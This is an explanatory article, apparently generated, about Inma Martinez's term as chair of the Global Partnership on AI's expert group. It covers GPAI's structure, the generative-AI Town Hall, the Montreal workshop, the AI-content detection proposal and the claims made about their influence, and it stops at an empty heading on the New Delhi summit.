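# Inma Martinez as chair of the expert group of the Global Partnership on AI

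## What was the expert group, and how did Martinez come to lead it?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative in which governments work with independent experts on the responsible use of AI. (EU law also uses "GPAI" for "general-purpose AI", an unrelated term.) It began in June 2020 with fifteen members. The experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), about 150 people from universities, companies, civil society, trade unions and public institutions. Inma Martinez, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser whom Spain had nominated, took over as chair in November 2022 and in late 2023 stayed on for another year.

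### Origins and members

The partnership began as a plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada and President Emmanuel Macron of France announced before the G7 summit of June 2018. Their governments presented its mandate that December, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that helped establish a scientific consensus on the climate. The United States refused to join until May 2020 because it feared that the group would hamper AI development with rigid standards, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. It changed its position as it grew more worried about a world shaped by China's view of the technology.

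GPAI's founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they pledged to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI". Spain joined later. GPAI had 25 members by November 2022, and four more joined that month. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 and now includes 46 countries and the EU.

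GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) set the rules in Martinez's time. They say GPAI is to assess information about AI's impacts "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", wording still very close to the climate panel's mandate. But most of the text is about applied projects. GPAI was to leave high-level norms to others and stay out of national defence, and membership created no legal obligations.

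### How the parts fitted together

The GPAI Council had final authority. Ministers from all Members met as the Council once a year, and officials met three times a year as the Executive Council. One government led the Council for a year at a time, supported by the previous lead and the next one. Japan took over from France in November 2022, and India was due to follow.

Governments and experts met in the Steering Committee, which had twelve seats. Six went to governments, one to the chair of the MEG, and one each to experts from science, industry, civil society, the trade unions and international organisations. A contested decision needed a two-thirds majority. With every seat filled, that meant eight votes, so the governments and the other six members could each block a decision but not pass one alone.

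Experts in the working groups proposed projects. The Steering Committee combined the proposals into an annual Work Plan, after consulting the working groups on any changes, and sent the plan to the Executive Council, where governments decided whether to approve it. The experts, who alone were responsible for a project's conclusions, then did the work and submitted drafts to both bodies for comment. The MEG reviewed the result before it went to the Council.

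The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich market economies, hosted a Secretariat for the Council and the Steering Committee. Separate Expert Support Centres served the experts. CEIMIA in Montreal covered responsible AI and data governance, and a centre in Paris at Inria, the French national computer science institute, covered the future of work and innovation. A third centre, in Tokyo, came later.

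The Secretariat was also funded separately from the support centres and the projects. Members were to fund it in equal shares. Alan Paic, the head of the Secretariat, said in October 2023 that France and Canada had historically provided the baseline budget for projects. He was speaking in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting, in the session *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), of which only a raw and often garbled caption transcript exists. At the launch, Canada had promised up to C$15 million over five years, Science|Business reported. The 2022 rules allowed any Member to contribute to a common pool of seed money, but almost a year later Paic still described the pool as something to come. Partners could also support individual projects with money or staff, but a single Member could block significant support by objecting.

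### The experts and their chair

Under GPAI's Terms of Reference, each Member could nominate up to three experts, and anyone else with relevant expertise could apply with a CV and a statement of interest. The Steering Committee recommended candidates, and the Executive Council appointed them for renewable three-year terms. Experts did not represent a country or employer, even when a government had nominated them. The number of experts could not exceed six times the number of Members, so a partnership of 29 Members could have at most 174.

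The experts were unpaid. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the expected effort at six to eight hours a month, and experts had to find their own funding for travel. By late 2023, 56% of them came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from governments and 2% from trade unions, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). Trade unions had only three of the 150 experts but, like the scientists, had one reserved seat on the Steering Committee.

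The experts elected their chair every year by majority vote, and the support centres ran the election. Candidates had to come from science, industry, civil society, the trade unions or international organisations, which excluded experts from the public sector. A chair could win re-election twice, so nobody could serve more than three years in a row.

The chair had few powers. The most important was co-chairing the Steering Committee with the government leading the Council, a role that came automatically with the post. The chair also sat on the editorial committee for the MEG's annual report and decided how confidential the group's own meetings were. The Executive Council approved projects and budgets and appointed experts, while each working group chose its own two co-chairs. A chair who wanted to change how GPAI worked therefore had to persuade others, especially the governments.

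### The four working groups

The founders set four themes in 2020, and every expert's project work fell under one of them. The remits below come from GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts prepared for the 2022 Tokyo summit.

The Responsible AI group had 64 experts from 25 countries. It worked on ways to put ethical principles into practice in particular sectors, to reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems, and to audit or certify systems for trustworthiness. Its members insisted that responsibility rests with the people and institutions that build and use AI, not with the AI itself.

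The Data Governance group wanted the data used in AI systems to be collected and managed responsibly, with attention to the people it describes. It considered collective and Indigenous rights over data as well as privacy. It also studied privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts use data without exposing it, and institutions that manage data on other people's behalf, such as data trusts.

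The Future of Work group studied how AI affects workers and workplaces, and how employers could use it while preserving or even improving job quality, health and safety. It first gathered and analysed cases of AI in real workplaces, then tried out solutions and wrote guidelines for fair work.

Martinez joined the Innovation and Commercialisation group, which helped companies adopt and sell AI in line with the OECD's principles. The group concentrated on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and built practical tools for them, such as a portal that directed them to AI suppliers. It also wrote guidance on intellectual property.

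### From Spanish nominee to chair

Martinez came from business rather than research. GPAI's profile of her, *Inma Martinez*, says she started in investment banking and telecommunications, then moved into technology ventures around the mobile internet, streaming and the connected car. She had advised a British trade agency, Spain's economy ministry and working groups at the European Commission, and had written books on the car industry and on commercial space. A biography from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, also titled *Inma Martinez*, adds that she was a venture partner at Deep Science Ventures, a British firm. GPAI's profile describes her as one of the world's leading digital pioneers but names no company or product of hers, so the claim is hard to check. In Kyoto she described herself as a scientist. The profile lists no research post, though by 2023 she was a guest lecturer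 at Imperial College's business school in London and directed a master's programme in AI at Loyola University in Spain.

She told the same audience in Kyoto that the Spanish government had nominated her in 2021. In her letter for GPAI's 2023 report, she also gives 2021 as the year of her appointment and describes herself as a "Member-Nominated Expert", the category for people nominated by a government. Only she says that the government was Spain's, but there is no reason to doubt her, because GPAI listed her under Spain in its project documents.

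Her first work there was on farming. In Kyoto she presented a project on AI for small agricultural businesses as one she had initiated when she joined. GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2021), published that November, lists the project among its future plans, and work started in February 2022 under Martinez and Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These dates are consistent with her account, but it would be more exact to say that she co-founded an offshoot. According to OECD's *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector* (2025), the project grew out of the working group's existing project on AI adoption by small companies, which two other experts, Ingo Hoffmann and Laurence Liew, were leading.

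In the group's report for the following year, Françoise Soulié-Fogelman and Liew thanked Martinez and Rus as project leaders (GPAI, 2022). Martinez thus seems to have gone from leading one project to chairing the expert group, after little more than a year as an expert.

Her predecessor was Joanna Shields, a British baroness who had chaired the MEG for its first two years. In her foreword to GPAI's 2022 expert report, Shields introduced Martinez as "our next MEG Plenary Chair" but gave no details of the vote. The rules in force in 2021 already required the chair to be elected each year by majority, so Martinez presumably won an election, but it is unknown whether she had an opponent. A year later the experts confirmed her by acclamation, without a counted ballot.

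Martinez was the sole chair of the MEG and co-chair of the Steering Committee. Her fellow co-chair in her first year was Yoichi Iida, a senior official at Japan's communications ministry, and GPAI's *Yoichi Iida* gives him the matching title. No known GPAI document lists her as co-chair of the MEG, and the rules provided for no such post. Some documents use an older name for the MEG chair, "Plenary Chair". The name dates from the planning stage, when the French government's draft *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* used "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" for an annual conference. GPAI later applied that name to the whole community of experts.

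### The Tokyo summit

The handover coincided with GPAI's summit in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022, where Japan took over leadership of the Council and ministers welcomed India as next in line. According to *India to take over as chair of Global Partnership on AI* (2022), India had won its election with more than two thirds of the first-preference votes. Martinez would have to deal with both governments, and with those of Canada and the United States, which came next in the vote and took two further government seats on the Steering Committee.

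GPAI's ministers also issued their first declaration in Tokyo. Iida explained in Kyoto that the declaration was meant to remedy weaknesses Japan had seen in the partnership, including its difficulty in getting a message out to the rest of the world. In the text, which GPAI (2022) published on the second day, the ministers welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye as new Members. They also welcomed the experts' contributions and annual report, but only "took note" of their recommendations, a diplomatic phrase that carries no commitment. They did encourage Members to work closely with the MEG on the projects for 2023.

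On the same day, the Council approved the revised Terms of Reference. The ministers said the revision was meant to strengthen the dialogue between Members and experts and to prepare a way of financing projects. Some of the new provisions do serve the dialogue, such as a requirement that working groups hold workshops with interested Members. A less publicized change affected the Steering Committee, which in 2021 had five government representatives and six from outside government. The revision gave each side six, so the experts lost their majority of one just as Martinez arrived, although that majority would rarely have decided a vote because decisions required two thirds.

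Japan's theme for its year was a "resilient society". The ministers supported it in a single line about deploying AI and empowering citizens, but did not say what the phrase covered. The experts' report for 2023 lists it as a priority alongside climate change, human rights and global health.

Iida also wanted experts to have more of an audience, and he counted over 20 side events at which they had presented their views. Eleven months later, Martinez told the forum in Kyoto that Tokyo was "probably one of the best events I have ever attended", and she particularly praised the sessions with academics and industry. Iida, whose government had hosted the Tokyo event, had just spoken on the same panel.

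## How did she try to change the work between experts and governments?

Before Martinez took over, the experts had already told governments that the relationship between them needed to be stronger. They called this their overarching priority for the coming year in GPAI's 2022 expert report. They asked each government to "adopt" projects from the 2023 plan, either by joining the group that steered a project or by helping to expand it and put it into practice. Shields wrote in her foreword that GPAI needed to trust its experts, listen to them and let their knowledge guide it, and that it was vital for Members to turn the research into practical action.

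Experts and governments cooperated before 2023, but very few governments took part. The experts gave four examples in 2022. British government bodies worked with them on three, about data institutions for the climate, data justice and a shared store of data for reaching net-zero emissions. Singapore worked with them on the fourth, about privacy-enhancing technologies. Britain and Singapore also provided most of the outside money. According to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), the Montreal centre had raised more than C$7.7 million by March 2024, including C$5.4 million from Britain and C$1.5 million from Singapore.

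### Her view of the work

Martinez explained how she thought the work should go when an audience member in Kyoto asked about GPAI's plans. According to the IGF captions, she said Members set out their concerns and the experts then considered how they, as working scientists, would deal with them. The experts proposed projects, the Council funded them, and the project teams looked for outside specialists. For her own farming project, she had approached a Japanese agency for agricultural technology, whose director general now joined the team's meetings every two weeks.

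Her account starts with the governments, whereas under GPAI's rules a project started with a proposal from the experts. Her tone also differed from that of Shields, who wanted the experts to guide the governments. Martinez said that the experts "serve at the pleasure of the members" (transcript in Digital Watch, *GPAI*, 2023), though she added that Members left them free to propose approaches. She also said that the Council wanted the experts to provide solutions that countries could put into use, as well as policy advice.

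This approach fits the complaint of 2022, since governments are more likely to use work that answers their own questions. But experts who wait for governments to name a problem may neglect the ones that governments would rather not discuss. Martinez partly allowed for this in her letter for GPAI's 2023 report, where she asked for a protocol by which experts could bring new developments to Members' attention and call a meeting quickly.

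### Generative AI and the need for speed

In the same letter, Martinez wrote that advanced AI had made the harms of AI exponentially worse. She listed unequal treatment by algorithms, bias, neglect of other cultures' values, misinformation on a huge scale and damage to young people's mental health on social platforms. She gave no figures and did not explain how generative AI had added to the mental health damage, which people already blamed on social media.

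She was more specific in interviews. She told Travel Weekly that the first problem with training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, was energy use, and the second was the poor quality of some training data. She also worried that chatbots spread misinformation by inventing answers to fill gaps in their knowledge. She understood the technology itself less well, saying that ChatGPT searches a database of training content, when a language model composes its answers from patterns it learned in training.

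By March 2024 she was also warning about crime. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governments Eye Disclosure Requirements for AI Development Labs* (2024), she told a London audience that people had begun using generative AI to create convincing phishing messages and malware that keeps changing its code. She wanted open-source models monitored as closely as private companies' models, and she predicted that most governments would make AI labs disclose what they were building and why. She thought broader agreement would be hard because the International Organization for Standardization had told her that "safety" meant very different things in Britain and Spain.

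She also thought GPAI's yearly routine was too slow for a technology that, she said in Kyoto, "grows exponentially, not linearly". She did not say what was growing or how she measured it, but the timing of the 2023 plan supports her view of the routine. The experts had started collecting ideas for their 2023 projects in January 2022 and put the plan to ministers in Tokyo that November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, eight days after the summit ended. The experts' summary of the plan did not mention generative AI.

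Martinez called the release "unexpected", but the experts had warned in their 2022 report that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which such chatbots run, were opaque, hard to control and open to use for misinformation and fraud. They also argued for more nimble regulation, pointing out that the EU's data protection law had taken years to go from proposal to application. However, their own procedure gave them no quick way to act on the risk.

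### The Town Hall

According to Martinez, the US representatives asked her to depart from the planned programme and provide a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to the challenges Members faced. In January 2023 she called together the support centres and the co-chairs of the working groups and proposed a town hall. She took the format from start-ups, which use it to discuss problems without regard to rank, and hoped it would bring down the barriers between experts and Members.

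In her letter, she said the MEG was able to react because she had a direct relationship with one of the Members. That was candid, but it means the response depended on whom the chair happened to know. The response was not especially fast either, because about four months passed between her proposal and the meeting.

The experts held the Town Hall online on 15 May 2023 and invited every Member. They first presented what they saw as the risks and opportunities of generative AI, then took questions on anything. Some Members asked basic questions, such as how to define generative AI and what its benefits and risks were. Others asked which risks existing law did not cover, and whether models that people can use for almost anything need broader requirements than other AI. Members also asked who should be liable at each stage of a system's life, how to tell AI-generated content from human work,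 and how to deal with copyright and personal data. Several raised threats to democracy and education. Members asked so many questions that the experts offered to answer more of them after the meeting, in writing or otherwise.

The experts recommended giving scientists and AI developers access to resources, so that companies would not be the only ones developing generative AI. They argued that society benefits when AI developers have the tools and guidelines to judge whether they are building it responsibly. They did not specify the resources or say who should pay for them. They probably meant computing power, since they had written in their 2022 report that most research on foundation models took place in companies because it required computing power.

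It is hard to judge how useful the meeting was to governments, because in their report the experts summarised the questions but not their answers, did not name the countries that asked, and gave no attendance figure. They also used the meeting to propose SAFE, a project on generative AI across all four working groups, intended partly to give Members a group of experts to consult as needs arose.

### The Montreal workshop

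The Innovation Workshop, held in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023, went further than the Town Hall by having officials help design projects. Martinez credited the idea to CEIMIA, which had proposed such a workshop in earlier years. She wrote that the MEG and the support centres had "fought hard" to make the event happen, but did not say who or what had stood in the way. In Kyoto she said she wanted to find out whether everyone meant the same thing by a risk, and whether a European country had the same priorities as one in the Americas.

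Before the event in Montreal, the organisers surveyed Members about their challenges and priorities, and they presented the results on the first day. They used the "double diamond", a design method with two rounds. In the first, participants explore a problem from many sides and decide which part of it to tackle. In the second, they collect as many solutions as they can and choose the most promising. The method is meant to stop people settling on a solution before they have agreed on the problem. Mixed teams of experts and officials went through these steps, drew up roadmaps on the second day and pitched their proposals to the others.

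The organisers had planned three tracks:

- The governance track covered risk assessment, audits, standards, codes of conduct and a possible "CERN for AI", a shared research centre modelled on the European physics laboratory.
- The track on mitigating impacts covered misinformation, deepfakes, jobs, education and the effects of AI on democratic institutions.
- The climate track was to cover emissions, power generation and responses to environmental crises.

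They cancelled the climate track because too few participants were interested, although Members had made climate change one of GPAI's four priorities. But CEIMIA lists the link between AI and the environment among the workshop's themes, and the ideas that the experts took forward included a project on AI and climate risks.

According to GPAI's 2023 report, 80 participants from 18 countries attended the workshop, proposed 44 initiatives and gave it an average rating of 9 out of 10. CEIMIA, which organised it with the Paris centre, counted nearly 110 people, including 19 GPAI experts and 59 government delegates from 18 countries. Two months after the event, Janick Houde, who worked at CEIMIA, put the number of Member countries at 17 in *Recent participations of the CEIMIA team* (Houde, 2023). The experts and delegates in CEIMIA's count add up to 78, so GPAI's figure of 80 may leave out staff,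 observers and other guests.

Many governments took the workshop seriously enough to send people, but at least eleven of the 29 Members sent nobody, and only about one expert in eight attended. According to Houde, the experts who came were mostly working group co-chairs and project leaders. Officials therefore worked with the MEG's leading members and had little contact with the rest.

The other two figures are weaker evidence. A rating of 9 out of 10 suggests people enjoyed the event, but GPAI did not publish the number of replies or the questions. The 44 initiatives were ideas, and some overlapped. At least three were campaigns or programmes to teach the public about AI. None of these numbers can show whether a government changed a policy or paid for a project because of the workshop.

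The experts put five projects from the workshop on their list for 2024. They covered access to computing power, a GPAI Academy, audits of AI developers' compliance with safety codes, a "collaboration space" for GPAI, and the climate. All five needed money beyond the basic budget from Canada and France, so the experts asked Members to adopt projects, as they had in 2022. This time a faster approval procedure was available, which the Steering Committee and the Executive Council had recently agreed on.

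India was working on the same problem, so any improvement in relations in 2023 was not due to Martinez and the support centres alone. Kavita Bhatia, an official at India's IT ministry, said in Kyoto that the main focus of the country's year as incoming lead had been closer collaboration between Members and experts. Experts presented their projects at public meetings that her ministry held with each of the four working groups that year, the last in early November.

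### The GPAI Academy

The GPAI Academy was the most detailed proposal to come out of Montreal. It aimed to teach the public about AI and to teach AI specialists how to deploy systems safely. The experts drew on seven of the workshop's proposals, including a learning portal, a programme for young people and a platform on retraining workers whose jobs AI might change or replace.

To avoid duplicating existing courses, a team would first map the available material and sort it by audience (teachers, workers, young people and citizens). GPAI would then bring the makers of that material together at public events, find out which subjects they had neglected and commission new content, such as five-minute YouTube videos. The experts suggested covering the energy use of AI models and the differences between countries' regulations.

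Martinez hoped the academy would improve the reputation of both governments and the AI community. She wrote that citizens blamed governments for reacting late to AI and the AI community for building something dangerous. But the plan had no budget, lead organisation or government sponsor, and it was aimed mainly at the public. It would have done little for the relationship between experts and Members.

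### Whom the experts represented

Martinez's approach also depended on who the experts were, since governments would hear mainly from them. In Kyoto she said the MEG's governance rules called for representation across genders and regions. The membership fell well short of that, and scientists outnumbered trade unionists by about 28 to one. Martinez said more than half of the members were "true AI scientists", but the report's lists also include legal scholars and a sociologist, whom GPAI presumably counted under science.

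Women made up 33% of the experts. Martinez said the gender gap was "not too bad" and spoke of a 15% difference. The gap between men and women was 34 percentage points, although she may have meant the distance from an equal split, which was 17 points. The experts promised in their report to increase the share of women but set no target.

She was more open about geography, explaining that Europeans were numerous because Members nominated experts and many Members were European. The experts wrote in their report that more countries should be represented, especially low- and middle-income ones. The number of experts listed with an African country beside their names rose from three in 2022 to six in 2023. Three of the six were from Senegal, which had joined GPAI in the meantime and was its only African Member. Alongside the Montreal workshop, the support centre, CEIMIA, held a smaller one on Africa,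 but its ten experts came from seven institutions, five of which were Canadian.

One of Martinez's two remedies was to choose each working group's two co-chairs from different continents where possible. In 2023 only the Responsible AI group and the Innovation and Commercialisation group had such a pair. The Future of Work group had one German and one Indian co-chair in 2022, but one German and one Spanish co-chair a year later. The working groups chose their own co-chairs, so she could encourage a better mix but not impose it. Women held five of the eight posts.

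Her other remedy was to invite outside specialists, particularly from developing countries and emerging markets. The experts could do this themselves, without a new Member joining or a government nominating someone. It could bring missing knowledge into a project quickly, as with the Japanese specialist on her farming team. But an invited specialist joined a single project, not the MEG, so the group's balance stayed the same.

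## What did the working groups produce, and do her claims about it hold?

In her letter for GPAI's 2023 report, Martinez described the expert group as a tool for "real solutions for real problems beyond policy". The working groups built some practical tools during her term, mostly for companies, but one of the projects she promoted most was a proposal for a new law.

### The proposal on detecting AI content

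In July 2023, experts from the Responsible AI group proposed that no organisation should release an advanced new generative model until it had demonstrated a reliable way to detect the model's output. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, as part of a project on social media governance. Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led the work. Eight of the sixteen authors were GPAI experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The other eight were invited specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, so this project at least had the outside help that Martinez favoured. She was not an author.

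The proposal would require the developer to offer the public a free detector when it released the model. A teacher, for example, could submit an essay and find out whether the model had written all or part of it.

The authors left the choice of method to the developer, who could watermark the text by hiding a pattern in the model's choice of words, or look for statistical features that distinguish the model's writing from a person's. Paraphrasing can weaken both signals. The developer could instead log everything the model wrote and search the log for close matches, as plagiarism software does. The authors thought this method more resistant to paraphrasing, though it requires storing whatever people use the model to write.

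Their precedent was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages between February and November 2019 while outside partners studied the risks. People were poor at recognising its text. Automatic classifiers were about 95% accurate on passages of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. OpenAI had shown that a company could test detection before release, but a detector that is wrong a quarter of the time is too unreliable to justify accusing a student of cheating.

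Knott and colleagues argued that social media companies needed detectors to counter disinformation campaigns, and that police needed them to counter phishing. AI companies would benefit too, because models can deteriorate when they train on AI-generated text. More generally, they believed that people have a right to know whether a person or a machine wrote what they are reading. They left hard questions open, including how accurate a detector must be, how it should treat text that a person has edited, and how governments could enforce the rule on small open-source developers.

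The project continued into Martinez's second year. In 2024 the team published *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues), on who should use detectors. Members of the project summarised their answer in a post on the OECD's AI site, *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* They wanted social media companies to scan for AI-generated content and, where possible, let users choose how much of it to see. They wanted news editors to check submissions and label what was AI-generated. The team also sided with critics of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot easily make users of such a model keep its safeguards. Limiting such models would make detection easier to enforce but would disadvantage the researchers and small companies that rely on them.

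OpenAI's experience provides the best argument for a legal requirement. Knott and colleagues cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had an internal detector for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, but had spent two years debating whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival did not. A company that acts alone may therefore lose customers, a risk that a rule for all companies would remove.

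According to the IGF captions, Martinez presented the idea in Kyoto as "Real tech addressing a technological problem. Not a policy, not a framework". This was wrong, because the proposal was for a principle for legislation and left the technology to the companies.

### Tools for companies, and research on data and work

Her slogan fits the Innovation and Commercialisation group better. By October 2023 its experts had launched a test version of their AI adoption portal for small companies. Martinez said it was running in Singapore, Germany and Poland, but gave no figures for its use.

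She used the slogan to praise the group's intellectual property project, which aimed to develop standard contract terms for sharing data and AI models so that companies would not have to negotiate every exchange from scratch. The team held workshops with the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and Duke University, and invited companies to help shape the terms. This is practical work, but at the end of 2023 the team was still consulting people and planning an "incubator" for 2024.

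Martinez's own project on farming had a much broader goal. She told the Kyoto audience that AI could help preserve land and water and feed ten billion people sustainably. She described whom the team was consulting but reported no results from farms.

The other two groups mainly did research and wrote guidance. The Data Governance group worked on a technical demonstration of privacy-enhancing technologies in health care. In its Co-Gen project, it studied what rights people should have over data they help to create, and extended the question to generative AI. It also looked at governments as suppliers of data for AI.

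The Future of Work group continued its project on fair work and published a report on generative AI, jobs and possible policy responses. It also planned to study the technology's effects on doctors and, with university students, its effects on the South American labour market. This research is not "beyond policy", although governments may need it more than they need another tool.

Many of the projects Martinez later presented had begun, at least as ideas, before she became chair. In GPAI's 2022 report, the experts listed privacy-enhancing technologies, intellectual property for small companies and the social effects of foundation models among their priorities. This supports her statement that the MEG had noticed the rise of generative models in 2022.

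### What SAFE was for

After the Town Hall, the experts proposed a new project, SAFE, with a dedicated team for the aspects of generative AI that the four working groups did not cover. Some of the team's members would continue their work on generative AI in their own groups. The team would advise Members and set up joint work with companies, start-ups and innovation labs.

In the 2023 report, the experts also called SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI) a "Generative AI Workforce", which describes the plan better than the official name. They outlined a standing advisory team but did not specify any safety test or standard for it to produce. The Council had still not approved SAFE that November, so the plan could not count towards the year's results.

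### Eighteen projects and ten concerns

The experts wrote in the same report that the MEG had "delivered 18 projects" in 2023, but their lists suggest about 15. They named 19 different projects under GPAI's four priorities. Three carried an asterisk because the Council had not approved them: SAFE, a project on repositories of public algorithms, and one on digital ecosystems for communities. Another three, about factory workers, doctors and the South American labour market, appear elsewhere in the report as new projects for 2024.

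That leaves 13 projects. The plan for 2024 includes two more that were already under way, one on designing AI systems and one on regulation and innovation. The experts may also have counted projects that ended during the year and were no longer listed. But 13 of the 15 were due to continue in 2024, so "delivered" cannot mean "completed" for most of them.

Martinez used the same number differently in her letter, where she wrote that 18 solutions to ten areas of concern were "currently in our pipeline". She also wrote that the MEG had drawn up protocols for algorithm repositories in public procurement. Only one project on the lists had a matching title, and it was one of the three that the Council had not yet approved.

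She attributed the ten areas to the Hiroshima Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, and said the co-chairs had compared their projects with the concerns in the May communiqué. But Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the G7 leaders had suggested only five topics in May: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

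The number ten probably comes from a later text, the ten draft principles for organisations developing advanced AI that the G7's digital ministers (2023) published on 7 September 2023. The first two concern safety measures before release and vulnerabilities afterwards, and Martinez mentioned risks and vulnerabilities in the same order when she showed her list in Kyoto.

The MEG's detection proposal fits the principle on watermarks and other ways to identify AI content, and its projects on climate and health fit the one on global challenges. But the ministers also asked developers to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, and no project title on the MEG's lists is about either. Martinez wrote that the experts had responded to "all points", although a few lines earlier she said existing projects covered only some of them.

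Even a good match shows only that a project and a principle share a subject. The principles set out what AI companies should do, but a research project does not make a company do it. In Kyoto, an employee of Amazon Web Services asked whether GPAI would report its progress against the G7's list. Martinez explained how the experts chose and staffed their projects, but did not say whether GPAI would.

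### The G7's request

In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders encouraged GPAI "to conduct practical projects" on generative AI. They also told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima Process in cooperation with GPAI and the OECD. Martinez overstated this role when she wrote that the G7 had "convened" GPAI to provide "specific advisory and strategic solutions", since the communiqué gave general encouragement rather than a commission.

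The Town Hall on 15 May cannot have been the origin of this request, because the G7's digital ministers (2023) had already asked on 30 April for GPAI "to conduct relevant practical projects" on the same five topics. The G7 leaders repeated the ministers' request almost word for word after the Town Hall. The experts implied in their report that the Town Hall had led to the request, writing that the leaders called on GPAI "following this initiative".

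The leaders went further than their ministers in one respect, turning a plan for future discussions into a formal process with a year-end deadline. There is no sign that the Town Hall influenced this either. A more likely link between the two bodies was Japan, which led both the G7 and GPAI that year. Iida, Martinez's co-chair on the Steering Committee, worked on both for his ministry.

In September the G7 ministers named GPAI, the OECD and UNESCO as possible partners for projects, including research on recognising AI-generated disinformation. They also welcomed the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, a competition that the three bodies were organising with others to find promising ideas, test them as prototypes and expand the successful ones. On 30 October the G7 leaders (2023) again asked for project-based cooperation with GPAI and the OECD, and on 1 December the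 G7 ministers (2023) called both organisations "knowledge partners". Martinez was therefore right that GPAI took part in the Hiroshima Process, though the OECD wrote the report on risks and opportunities that the ministers based their work on.

### Influence on American and European rules

Martinez's boldest claim was that governments had incorporated some of the MEG's work into "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she did not name the orders or directives. Paic had told the audience in Kyoto that some countries had already included the detection proposal in their legislation, but he did not name the countries either. When he spoke, the EU had not yet agreed its AI Act, and President Biden did not sign his executive order on AI until 30 October, about three weeks later.

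Biden's order covers the same subject. He told the Secretary of Commerce to report on methods for labelling and detecting AI-generated content and then to issue guidance. He also asked for recommendations on how federal agencies should label such content. But he did not require companies to provide a detector or to demonstrate one before releasing a model.

The GPAI project could plausibly have influenced the White House order. Bengio and Russell testified at a Senate hearing on AI oversight earlier in 2023, and as Knott and colleagues recalled in 2024, much of the discussion was about identifying AI-generated content. The project's members later wrote that the hearing had "furnished material" for the order. But senators had good reason to invite two of the world's best-known AI researchers whether or not they had worked with GPAI, and other people were also calling for watermarks. *Generative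 AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the proposal, came out only two days before the order, so any influence must have come through the July report or the authors themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's rule is closer to what the experts wanted. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". One of the possible methods listed in a recital is logging, which Knott and colleagues favoured and thought had received too little attention. But providers need to meet the standard only as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account, and the article does not require them to demonstrate a detector before release or offer it to the public for free.

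The project's members claimed more credit as time went on. In 2024 they wrote that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", had been influential in shaping the new rules. In the later post they wrote that the EU had incorporated their argument into the Act, but offered only the similar wording as evidence. This claim calls for caution, because they had noted in their own July 2023 report that the European Parliament had already voted in June for generative models to be transparent about AI-generated content, and that China had required providers to mark such content since the previous year. They asked the EU to make its requirement more precise, and the final text is more precise. They may have contributed to that change, but the only people known to say so worked on the project.

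It is easier to confirm that the proposal is part of the research literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large international group, cites the journal version. Even this recognition is not fully independent, because Bengio chaired the review.

According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Providers must supply both marking and detection.

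A code of practice completed on 10 June 2026 is even closer to the GPAI proposal. Paul Friedl described it in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). Providers that follow the code add at least two kinds of marking, such as metadata and an invisible watermark. They generally offer the public free detection, but may restrict access to detectors for watermarked free-form text. The code is voluntary, and providers can comply with the Act in other ways.

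One of Friedl's objections to the code also applies to the GPAI proposal. The more widely available a detector is, the more easily a forger can work out how to evade it. Knott and colleagues had suggested limiting the number of queries, which would slow forgers down. But a query limit would not help against people who use a system that adds no marks, so Friedl wanted large providers to help build tools that can recognise unmarked AI content.

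### The OECD reporting framework

The speaker agency Premium Speakers claims in its profile of Martinez that she led a G7 initiative on the safety of AI systems that "has become the OECD HAIP reporting framework". Under this framework, AI developers report publicly on how they apply the Hiroshima Process code of conduct.

The G7's documents do not support this. In September 2023 the ministers committed to developing the code themselves, and GPAI was one of several organisations they consulted. No known G7 document names Martinez as a leader of the work. The agency may have confused the code with SAFE, which has a similar name, but SAFE was still a proposal two months after the ministers made their commitment. The profile is also unreliable about her career. It mentions an appointment from 2026 but still calls her the current chair of the MEG. She became chair in November 2022, and the rules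 allowed only three consecutive years.

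## What happened at the New Delhi summit and afterwards?

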